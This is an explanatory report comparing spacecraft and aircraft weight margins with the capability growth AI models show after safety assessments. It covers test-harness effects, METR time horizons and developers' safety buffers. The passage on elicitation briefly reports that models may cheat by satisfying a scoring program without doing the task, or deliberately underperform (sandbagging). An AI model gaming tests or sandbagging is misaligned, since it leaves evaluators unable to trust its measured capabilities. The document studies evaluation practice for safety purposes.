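Grumman ran two weight-reduction programmes of its own. In "Scrape", it searched the structure for metal to shave off, and in the Super Weight Improvement Program (SWIP), it reconsidered the whole design. By then the engineering design was 95 percent complete, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history. Kelly and a dozen specialists went back through drawings that managers had already approved. Grumman also pressed its suppliers for lighter parts and urged NASA to keep the equipment it provided within the specified weights.

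Most of the changes saved only a few kilograms. These examples come from the NASA histories and include two from before the campaign:

| Change | Saving (kg) | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crew stands instead of sitting (1964) | 27 | |
| Two propellant tanks instead of four in the upper stage (1964) | 45 | $2 million and ten weeks |
| Foil blankets instead of rigid heat shields | 50 | |
| Metal structure replaces some electrical return wires | 36 (estimate) | |
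| Etched aluminium instead of thermal paint | 22 (estimate) | |
| Lighter landing gear | 9–14 (estimate) | |
| Smaller package for some electronics | 6 (estimate) | about $100,000 |

Changing to two tanks cost about $44,000 per kilogram saved, in the dollars of the time, though Grumman also wanted the reliability of a simpler system. Removing the seats was a much better bargain. Standing astronauts were closer to the windows, so the windows could be far smaller without reducing the view, and the cabin could be shorter.

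*Chariots for Apollo* credits Scrape and SWIP with removing 1,100 kg by the end of 1965, leaving a "comfortable margin". In the quarterly figures, however, the December margin was 273 kg, less than 2 percent. The lander's estimated mass had risen by 361 kg since June, so either it gained about 1,460 kg elsewhere or engineers had not yet counted all the savings. Even after the cuts, the lander would have been 952 kg over the old limit, so it needed both the cuts and the higher limit.

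The margin later improved. Encyclopedia Astronautica reports that the lander was at one point 495 kg under its limit, and that NASA credited SWIP for this.

### What the lighter lander cost

Kelly describes several problems that the weight savings caused. For example, Grumman had used very thin signal wire, which often broke when technicians connected or disconnected equipment. A stronger copper alloy solved the problem, but only after the fifth or sixth lander.

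Grumman also dissolved metal with chemicals until each part was only as thick as it had to be. This process, called chemical milling, left the surface more vulnerable to stress corrosion, which is cracking in metal under load in a corrosive environment. Grumman had to inspect for cracks and replace the parts most likely to fail. In a lecture quoted by Erickson, Gavin recalled that the engineers milled metal down to ten thousandths of an inch, about 0.25 mm. They tried eight thousandths but gave up after counting how few grains of metal remained across the thickness.

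Thin plumbing and corrosive propellant also led to persistent leaks. Thicker parts were the obvious fix but would have added weight, so Grumman spent many hours on work and testing to avoid them. It once had to take back the whole lower structure of a lander from the launch site to redo the seals. Lightweight propellant tanks made for the sixth and later landers developed small cracks in their welds during testing, though NASA suspected the welding process rather than the thickness of the metal. Many structural parts needed complicated machining, which delayed production.

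The lander's weight rose again after a fire killed three astronauts in a command module in January 1967, because Grumman had to fireproof the lander. Erickson reports that in September NASA's manager for the lander asked for possible weight reductions to be reviewed every two weeks. NASA also approved a version that was about 1,800 kg heavier, could stay on the Moon for three days instead of one and could carry a vehicle. That increase was out-of-scope growth, and NASA allowed for it.

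Gavin remembered weight as a problem "with us every day for 10 years". The lander nevertheless worked on all six Moon landings.

### The F-35B

The customers for the F-35B, the version that lands vertically, specified performance requirements instead of a weight limit. The aircraft had to take off within a set distance, fly a set range and bring back unused fuel and weapons. The most it can weigh and still meet these requirements depends on its engine thrust and drag, so the limit can change during development.

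Lockheed Martin first estimated the airframe's weight from data on previous aircraft. In early 2003 its engineers made a more detailed estimate from the volume and density of the structure, and it was 30 percent higher, Lewis reported in Flight International. The company had expected a gap of 20 to 25 percent and considered that acceptable so early in the design.

The excess did not look alarming because the airframe made up about a third of the F-35B's weight, so an extra 5 to 10 percentage points came to about 1 to 3 percent of the whole aircraft. Estimates for the other main systems were lower than past data had suggested. Lockheed Martin set up a review team and said it was confident of meeting the target.

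The programme had also left little room for further growth. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), reports that the programme office allowed for 3 percent weight growth during development, while DOT&E assumed 6 percent, which is closer to NASA's average for aircraft. DOT&E attributed most of a further 800 to 1,000 lb of potential weight growth to this difference. A three-point difference of about that size implies an aircraft of roughly 30,000 lb (13,600 kg).

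Art Sheridan, who later led the weight-reduction effort, had been raising the issue throughout 2003. The full effect on performance became clear in early 2004, as the programme prepared for its critical design review, and officials decided the aircraft was not ready. On 7 April, four years into a planned twelve, Lockheed Martin stopped normal work on all three versions of the F-35 and called in everyone working on them.

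### Where the weight came from

The F-35B has to fit a large lift fan, ducts and weapons inside its body, because anything carried outside would make the aircraft easier to detect by radar. Smithsonian magazine's *Weight Watchers* compares the task to designing a skeleton after the organs are in place. Building the structure around these large cavities made it heavier, and past aircraft were a poor guide to how much heavier.

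The programme had also accepted extra weight to save money. Off-the-shelf parts and parts designed to fit all three versions were cheaper but heavier than custom-made ones. "Quick-mate" joints, which let workers snap the main sections together, added about 1,000 lb. Sheridan told the magazine that the weight estimates had allowed for cost-saving measures, but that these added more weight than expected.

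About a year into development, the programme also enlarged the F-35B's weapons bay beyond what was required. The F-35B had to carry two 1,000 lb bombs inside, but the other two versions had to carry 2,000 lb bombs. The programme's director, Rear Admiral Steven Enewold, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-35, Ready for Prime Time?* (2005) that a common bay would make the versions more alike and reduce flight testing.

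### How overweight was it?

Published figures for the excess range from about 3,000 to 3,500 lb, partly because they measure different things. Smithsonian magazine reports that the aircraft was nearly 3,000 lb over its projected weight. A UK minister told Parliament in May 2004 that it was about 3,300 lb too heavy to meet its performance requirements with the thrust and drag expected at the time (Hansard, 2004). The programme office estimated that it needed to lose about 3,500 lb to meet every key requirement, according to DOT&E.

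More engine thrust would lower the last two figures even if the aircraft's weight stayed the same. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the programme cut about 2,700 lb and gained the "equivalent" of another 600 lb from propulsion improvements. These add up to 3,300 lb, the figure given in Parliament.

It is less clear how much of the 2,700 lb came from making the aircraft lighter. Lockheed Martin's September 2004 press release, *With Weight Issues Resolved, F-35 Focus Turns To Production*, says more than 2,700 lb of estimated weight was removed. DOT&E calls the same amount "savings/offsets" and attributes it to a lighter design, new ground rules for checking the requirements, and relief from some of the requirements. The new rules covered, among other things, how much reserve fuel the aircraft must keep and how it approaches a ship. A different flight profile let the F-35B meet its take-off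 and range requirements with 1,700 lb less fuel than its tanks could hold.

Real weight savings appear to have made up much of the total, based on figures in Smithsonian magazine. The Pentagon approved more than 500 recommendations, and the average change in the team's database saved 6 lb, so together they would have saved about 3,000 lb. This estimate is rough because some of the recommendations may have been changes to the rules.

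DOT&E still considered the programme's weight target optimistic. It expected the F-35B to be viable for the US Air Force, which needed only short take-offs, but saw significant risk in the Marine Corps' requirement to operate from ships. It also warned that the room reserved for future growth in power, volume and cooling was at risk. The shortage of cooling became a major expense years later.

### How Lockheed Martin cut the weight

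Lockheed Martin assigned 550 engineers to the task. It replaced the usual series of design boards with a single panel, which heard each idea and any objections, then decided in one sitting. Employees submitted more than 2,000 ideas on the first day. The company at first paid $50 for each accepted idea plus $50 for every pound saved, and later raised these to $100 per idea and $500 per pound. By February 2006 it had paid out more than $1.2 million.

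One new engineer found a way to remove a power panel by moving its functions to another panel, saving more than 20 lb. Using glue in place of some of the attachment area on thousands of small metal plates saved 21.5 lb. Another engineer proposed replacing the single large landing gear door with two smaller ones. The pair weighed more than the single door but caught less crosswind, so the tail fins could be smaller. Suppliers found another 586 lb of savings.

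The largest weight savings involved giving something up. The F-35B went back to the smaller weapons bay, which Enewold called "the linchpin" of the effort. All three versions lost their quick-mate joints, which made assembly slower and more expensive. Lockheed Martin also made more parts specific to one version, and these cost more to make and replace. DOT&E said the differences between versions meant more flight testing. The larger bay had been meant to avoid that expense.

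The programme office rejected about half a dozen proposals, including one to let the F-35B make gentler turns than originally required and another to remove some of the fire suppression equipment.

The changes cost about $4.8 billion, part of a $6.2 billion replanning of the programme. Deliveries slipped by 18 months. Planned entry into service moved back by two years for the Marine Corps and the Air Force and by one year for the Navy. The first F-35 built still had the old, heavier design.

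The other two versions also lost 1,300 lb, so not all of the money went on the F-35B. Even if each of them lost that much, the average cost would be about $900,000 per pound removed across the three designs. Across the whole planned US fleet, however, $4.8 billion is about $2 million per aircraft.

### A module that stayed the same weight

Apollo's service module makes a useful comparison, because the same NASA office managed it and it used the same rocket. These are its weights without the main propellant, from the same records as the lander's:

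| | Limit (kg) | Estimate (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| December 1962 | 5,216 | 4,629 |
| March 1963 | 4,763 | 4,436 |
| December 1963 | 4,763 | 4,518 |
| September 1964 | 4,627 | 4,559 |
| June 1965 | 4,627 | 4,550 |
| September 1965 | 4,627 | 4,683 |
| December 1965 | 4,627 | 4,591 |

The service module's estimated mass fell by 38 kg over three years, while the lander's rose by 47 percent. NASA lowered the service module's limit twice, by 589 kg in all. The module exceeded its limit only once in the quarterly records, by 56 kg in September 1965, and was back under it by December.

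Encyclopedia Astronautica mentions a later report that the command and service modules together would exceed their limits by more than 180 kg when loaded for a mission of just over eight days. But the service module's hardware had stayed within its budget during the years when the lander twice exceeded its own.

### Which explanations hold up?

Bidders have a reason to promise a light vehicle, and both the lander and the F-35 came out of competitions, but NASA was as optimistic about the lander's weight as Grumman was. Erickson notes that the concept Grumman presented in December 1961 closely matched NASA's own estimates, including the weight. NASA also told bidders that it was choosing a contractor, not a design, which gave them less reason to understate the weight. North American Aviation had also won the service module contract in a competition, and that module did not grow.

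A better explanation for the difference may be that the designs were at different stages. North American won its contract in November 1961, so it had a year's head start when the first weights in the table were recorded. Grumman had only just won its contract and had not yet settled the lander's shape. Giving both craft the same percentage allowance would have been wrong for at least one of them.

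Overstated heritage caused trouble on many satellites but explains less here. Nobody had built anything like the lander before. F-35 engineers made a related mistake by relying too heavily on the weights of past aircraft, but they were borrowing data rather than hardware. The off-the-shelf parts existed as promised but weighed more than parts designed for a fighter.

Late changes clearly contributed to both overruns. The plainest example is the F-35B's larger weapons bay, which the programme added and then removed after finding the aircraft too heavy. But much of the lander's early growth came from trying to make it safe enough for its original mission. That would count as in-scope growth today, and the right protection against it was a larger margin at the start. Changes do not always lead to an overrun. The service module's weight stayed level even though the module changed considerably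 when NASA moved to a second version of the spacecraft that could dock with the lander.

The record is consistent with the suspicion that projects use up margin because they have it, but doesn't prove it. NASA raised the lander's weight limit in early 1964, and within six months the lander had used up nearly all of the increase, while the service module, whose limit kept falling, stayed light. But NASA may have raised the lander's limit because it knew the lander would need the weight, and lowered the service module's because that module wouldn't.

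A 1966 decision shows more clearly how savings in one part of a vehicle make extra weight easier to accept in another. NASA had to choose between a radar and a lighter optical tracker to guide the lander back to the command module. It chose the radar, which the astronauts strongly preferred, and the extra weight mattered little because SWIP had already reduced the lander's weight. This was a sensible use of margin.

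The harm done by weight growth depends on the aircraft's weight limit as well as the amount of growth. The conventional F-35 came from the same competition as the vertical-landing version, shared many of its heavy parts and exceeded its planned weight by a similar amount. That growth threatened to end the vertical-landing version, but the conventional one could still narrowly meet its key requirements because it lands on a runway.

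### After the margin is gone

Both programmes needed more than lighter parts. NASA raised the lander's weight limit by about 3,000 kg between 1962 and 1965, nearly three times the weight that Scrape and SWIP removed. The F-35B had no equivalent of a bigger rocket, but it gained some thrust, and its customers accepted smaller bombs and easier test conditions. Sheridan called requests to relax requirements "a last resort", because officials would not consider them until the engineers had shown that nothing else worked.

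Weight that has been cut also tends to come back. Lockheed Martin made its weight control office permanent. Its director said the F-35B's weight had stayed level from October 2004 to May 2006, which experienced colleagues had thought impossible. Enewold was more cautious and worried that the cuts might have removed "good weight", the structure that makes an aircraft durable.

NASA found a way to use spare weight and still be able to take it back. Before Apollo 12, the lander was light enough for George Low, who then managed the Apollo spacecraft, to raise the allowance for scientific equipment from 136 to 156 kg. Low made the scientists agree in advance that the extra 20 kg would be removed first if the lander got heavier again.

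### When margins are too large

Some engineers worry more about margins being too large than too small. Karpati and colleagues argue that overly cautious margins have made NASA's satellites larger and more expensive than necessary, and that the money could have paid for more missions. Their evidence comes from temperature control, where Goddard Space Flight Center requires every component to stay at least 5°C inside its temperature limits. Engineers check this by assuming that the strongest sunlight, the most worn coatings and the highest power use they can foresee all occur at once.

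On seven missions, readings from 209 sensors showed that the hardware ran an average of 16°C cooler than the worst-case hot prediction. The only parts to exceed the predictions were one sensor on a solar array and some actuators, which ran up to 2°C too hot about 1 percent of the time. Most of the satellites had outlived their planned missions.

Much of this hidden margin came from another team's uncertainty. For a rainfall satellite that Goddard was building, the worst-case assumptions raised the hot-case temperature predictions by about 12°C on average, and 9°C of that came from assuming that every component would use its maximum power. The 5°C margin was added on top of the 12°C.

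The explicit margin alone adds 0.3 to 0.7 kg of radiator for every 100 W of heat a satellite must shed, and 4 to 6 W of heater power to keep the larger radiator from overcooling the equipment. A satellite that gives off 600 W of heat would carry about 2 to 4 kg more and need 24 to 36 W more for its heaters. Karpati and colleagues mention a popular claim, which they call an urban legend, that each kilogram of a spacecraft costs $1 million over its lifetime. If that were true, the extra radiator would cost $2 million to $4 million, not including the cost of strengthening the structure to hold it.

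Even the Lunar Module carried strength it never used. Its designers knew so little about the Moon's surface that they prepared for anything from deep dust to hard ice, with two-foot (60 cm) holes and boulders. The legs could compress about 18 inches (46 cm) to absorb a hard landing. According to Kelly, the astronauts landed so gently that the legs usually compressed only a couple of inches.

Even so, the legs were not a mistake, because Grumman had to design them before anyone knew how soft the landings would be. Most satellites run cooler than their thermal engineers predict, but most also end up heavier than their first designs, so the temperatures do not show that mass allowances are too generous. A project could safely reduce one margin while increasing the other, provided that it checks each against its own record.

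## How much can an AI model's capabilities grow after they are assessed?

Better tools can sharply raise an AI model's test scores without any change to the model. On a benchmark of puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard test setup and 100 percent in one adapted to it, according to results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. There is much less evidence on how much further training after a test improves a model. Growth from one model to the next is better measured, and the length of software task that the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months.

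A capability assessment tests whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out an advanced cyberattack. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on the practices of leading AI developers, describes three common approaches. Developers may compare a new model's scores with those of an older model they already consider safe. They may test for one skill that experts regard as a bottleneck. Or they may simulate much of an attack, for example by having novices carry out a series of laboratory steps with and without the model's help. Developers then decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level at which their policy requires stronger safeguards.

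The result applies to one version of the model, with certain tools and a certain amount of computing time. People may later get more out of the model for several reasons:

- The developer trained it further after the test.
- Somebody fine-tuned it, which means training it a little more for a particular purpose.
- It has better tools or prompts.
- It spends more computing time on each task.
- It works together with other models.
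- The testers did not bring out everything it could already do.

The last of these is a measurement error rather than growth, but it creates the same problem for a developer who relied on the score. A successor model is more like a new vehicle than an old one that has gained weight.

### The 2023 estimate

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its main training. It groups them into tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that guides a model through many steps), choosing the best of several answers, and generating data for further training.

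The techniques helped with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the gains to a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Suppose a web browser raises a model's score from 40 to 50 percent, and training with five times as much compute would have done the same. The browser's compute-equivalent gain is then five. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of more than five, and some had a gain of more than 20.

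They ran no experiments of their own, and the models they covered are now old. Most newer measurements are in benchmark points, which are harder to compare. Rises from 10 to 35 percent and from 65 to 90 percent are both 25 points but may represent very different improvements, whereas a kilogram is the same anywhere on a spacecraft.

### One model in two test setups

The clearest recent measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026. A model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

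In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored so badly on the benchmark. The standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the setup dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise long records instead of cutting them off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

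The gap was even larger for a later model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports best scores of 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long records. With both setups at maximum reasoning effort, the scores are 62.7 and 98.6 percent.

Other companies achieved similar gains with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents reported a score of 99.95 percent using its own open-source software in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Nvidia researchers reached 100 percent with a supervisor program that managed the model's memory, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article.

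| Model | Standard setup (%) | Other setup (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3 | 38.3 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5, Strands Agents' software | 30.2 | 99.95 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5, Nvidia's software | 30 | 100 | 70 |

The last four gains might have been larger if the scale did not end at 100 percent. Strands Agents ran its own test, so its games may differ from those used for the official score of 30.2 percent.

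OpenAI's gain with GPT-5.6 Sol was not really growth, because the company already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Ordinary users therefore had the stronger version while the benchmark measured the weaker one. The gains with Opus 5 are closer to true growth after assessment, because other companies got them by building software around a finished model.

ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it now reports both scores. A developer checking a model against a capability threshold needs the higher score, because users will have the better tools. The Frontier Model Forum recommends both consistent testing across models and proper elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do, but these two aims can conflict, as with ARC-AGI-3.

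Gains this large are probably not typical. Remembering earlier moves helps in these games, and the standard setup made that difficult. A model answering a single chemistry question would gain little from the same settings.

### More computing time per task

Users can often choose how much reasoning a model does before it acts. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Cost ($) | Adapted setup (%) | Cost ($) |
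|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 49,791 | 96.7 | 23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | 38,166 | 98.0 | 21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 48,090 | 98.4 | 19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | 40,705 | 99.9 | 18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 37,317 | 98.4 | 18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 26,098 | 98.6 | 17,332 |

In the standard setup, raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points to the score. The gains shrank from 21 points between low and medium to about 3 between extra high and maximum. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, gains from longer reasoning typically level off. In the adapted setup, effort made almost no difference because every score was close to 100 percent.

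The setup affected the model's score more than its reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapted setup than at maximum effort in the standard one.

The run at maximum reasoning effort had the lowest total cost in both setups, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. A tester who chose a low effort setting to save money would have paid more in the standard setup and recorded less than a third of the best score.

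OpenAI published GPT-5.6's safety test results as curves over different levels of effort instead of single scores. The curves show whether performance was still rising at the highest effort tested. If it was, a user with more computing time could probably get better performance from the model.

### Further training and fine-tuning

Outside testers often get a model before it is finished. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, recorded its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. In a later report, METR calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early".

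In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) roughly estimates how much capability changes between versions of a model. In METR's chart of Anthropic's models, two unnamed models shared dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of one model. The models in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points on an overall capability index. The index had been rising by 29 points a year, so the difference equals about three weeks of normal progress.

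If that is right, the gain from late training is small compared with the gains from new tools. But the estimate is based on two pairs that a reader matched by date, and an overall index can hide a large improvement in a single dangerous skill.

Training can also continue after release. OpenAI says it keeps changing its models. The comparison scores it reports for older models come from recent versions of those models, it says, and may differ slightly from the scores it first published.

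There are few good public measurements of how much later fine-tuning improves a model's capabilities. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it. If a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with the hardware can fine-tune it.

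*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning contest score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles, rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which often means training a model briefly on each new puzzle. The contestants may also have started from better models, so the 67-point gain can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

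There is even less evidence about several models working together. Nvidia's supervisor is the closest example, but it also managed the model's memory. Since better memory alone produced most of the gain for GPT-6 Astra, its supervision may have added little.

### Was the first score too low?

Testers can reduce elicitation errors by adjusting the setup before they start counting results. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose suitable software to run it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. They check whether it had enough computing budget and whether it cheated by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

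These checks can raise or lower the score, because too small a budget makes a model look weaker than it is and undetected cheating makes it look stronger. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model may also score low because it refuses to answer dangerous questions that it could have answered, or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Better tools do not solve sandbagging or cheating, and Mowshowitz warns that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to watch for both.

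Nobody can measure the whole elicitation gap, because nobody knows the best score a model could reach. A better result only sets a minimum for the gap. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 25 points, and a third setting might have revealed a larger one.

### Growth from one model to the next

New models improve on old ones even when the test setup stays the same. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent, all within 2026.

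News reports often mixed gains from new models with gains from better setups. The Next Web found that a comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent had spread widely, including in its own coverage. Of the 92 points between those scores, 55 came from the new model and 37 from the new setup. The update from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 added less than 8 points in the standard setup, about a fifth of the gain from changing GPT-6's setup.

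METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^b)

The number b describes how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the time horizon, that probability is one half. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, measured by how long the task takes a person. A model usually works several times faster.

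*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At that rate, they double about every three and a half months, compared with every seven and a half before. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months.

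The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

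### How certain are the growth rates?

Estimates of a model's time horizon can be very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end was so high because METR had too few long tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had at the time.

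The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would cause an error that does affect the growth rate.

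Equal growth in the time horizon may not mean equal growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent models are well past this range, so their doublings probably reflect more progress than some earlier ones did.

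### Growth on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, complete the work its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists these shares of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
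|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4–8 hours | 13 | 35 |

In October, the agents completed the longer tasks more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. If success keeps falling by about 11 points each time task length doubles, even beyond eight hours, that length roughly quadrupled. This would mean a doubling every three and a half months, which is close to METR's rate.

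These figures combine the growth of individual models with the growth from one model to the next. OpenAI could have improved its agents' tools as well as its models over those months, and researchers may have given the agents different tasks as they learned what the agents could do. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, and in October it ranged from 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users to 79 percent for monitoring training runs.

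AI capabilities look less impressive if agents have to be reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares agents' 80 percent horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80 percent of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. A benchmark may therefore estimate the growth rate at low reliability fairly well but greatly overstate what a model can be trusted to do alone.

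### How well did forecasts match the outcome?

Several recent forecasts of benchmark progress were too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one made in early 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. The forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

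Taken literally, that is growth of 140 percent in the two and a half months between the two Claude models. Some of it may be measurement error, because 12 hours is well within the older model's confidence interval. But METR gave its May warning about horizons above 16 hours alongside its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This suggests that the model had reached roughly 16 hours with more than half the year left.

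The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was also surprised. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was under 4 percent in even their most aggressive forecast. The 1.7 figure is uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

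ARC-AGI-3's designers expected AI to need more moves than people even when it could solve the games. But in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels.

Forecasts of practical work have instead been too high. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by several of the same forecasters, implied tasks more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observed at an 80 percent success rate.

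These examples are too few to establish an average forecasting error, and people are more likely to write about forecasts that failed badly. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. METR's results on checkable tasks showed no such slowdown as of November 2026, but the forecast cannot be scored yet.

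### Smooth growth or sudden jumps?

Progress looks smooth when researchers average it over many tasks and models. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released since 2019 much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises towards infinity by a finite date.

Scores on a single benchmark can jump. OpenAI's models went from under 1 percent to over 60 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in two steps, and ARC Prize called the second a "step-function change". Part of such a jump comes from the benchmark's scale, because if a benchmark is too hard for every model, scores stay flat at first, even if the models are improving, and then rise suddenly.

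Sometimes the data show both a jump and faster growth. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's index shows a jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by faster growth. In its assessment, METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. According to the post, a jump combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well.

Averages can also hide jumps in individual skills. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. ARC Prize saw something similar in its games, where the best models generally played about as efficiently as people once they had worked out the rules. If many skills switch from failure to success at different times, the average rises smoothly, but a capability threshold may depend on just one of those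 skills.

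## What room for capability growth do AI developers and rules already leave?

AI developers leave some room for growth, but they rarely say how much. Anthropic once kept a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to justify a precise one. Developers now rely mainly on repeating their assessments. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin that accounts for later capability gains, but it doesn't specify the margin's size.

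### Alert levels and assessment intervals

A developer can set an alert level below a capability threshold, so that a model gets closer study or stronger safeguards before it reaches the threshold. The developer can also limit how much a model may improve, or how much time may pass, before the next assessment.

Magic, which builds coding models, sets its alert level at a score of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark. If a model scores higher, Magic has to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies, including Magic's. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". In the company's 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the alert threshold for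 cyberattacks but below the critical level, and the company sped up its work on safeguards.

The alert level has to be far enough below the threshold to cover the growth between two assessments. Suppose a developer keeps a 6× buffer in effective compute and reassesses a model each time its effective compute grows 4×. A model that barely passes one assessment can grow by 4× before the next, which leaves a buffer of 6 / 4 = 1.5×. If the developer waited for 8× growth, the model could cross the threshold before the next assessment.

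Better tools and prompts can quickly use up what is left of the buffer. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would. Combining one such technique with 4× growth gives more than 20×, well over the 6× buffer. A developer that counts only training therefore also needs either a time limit or tests that already include the best available tools.

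### Anthropic's numbers, and why it dropped them

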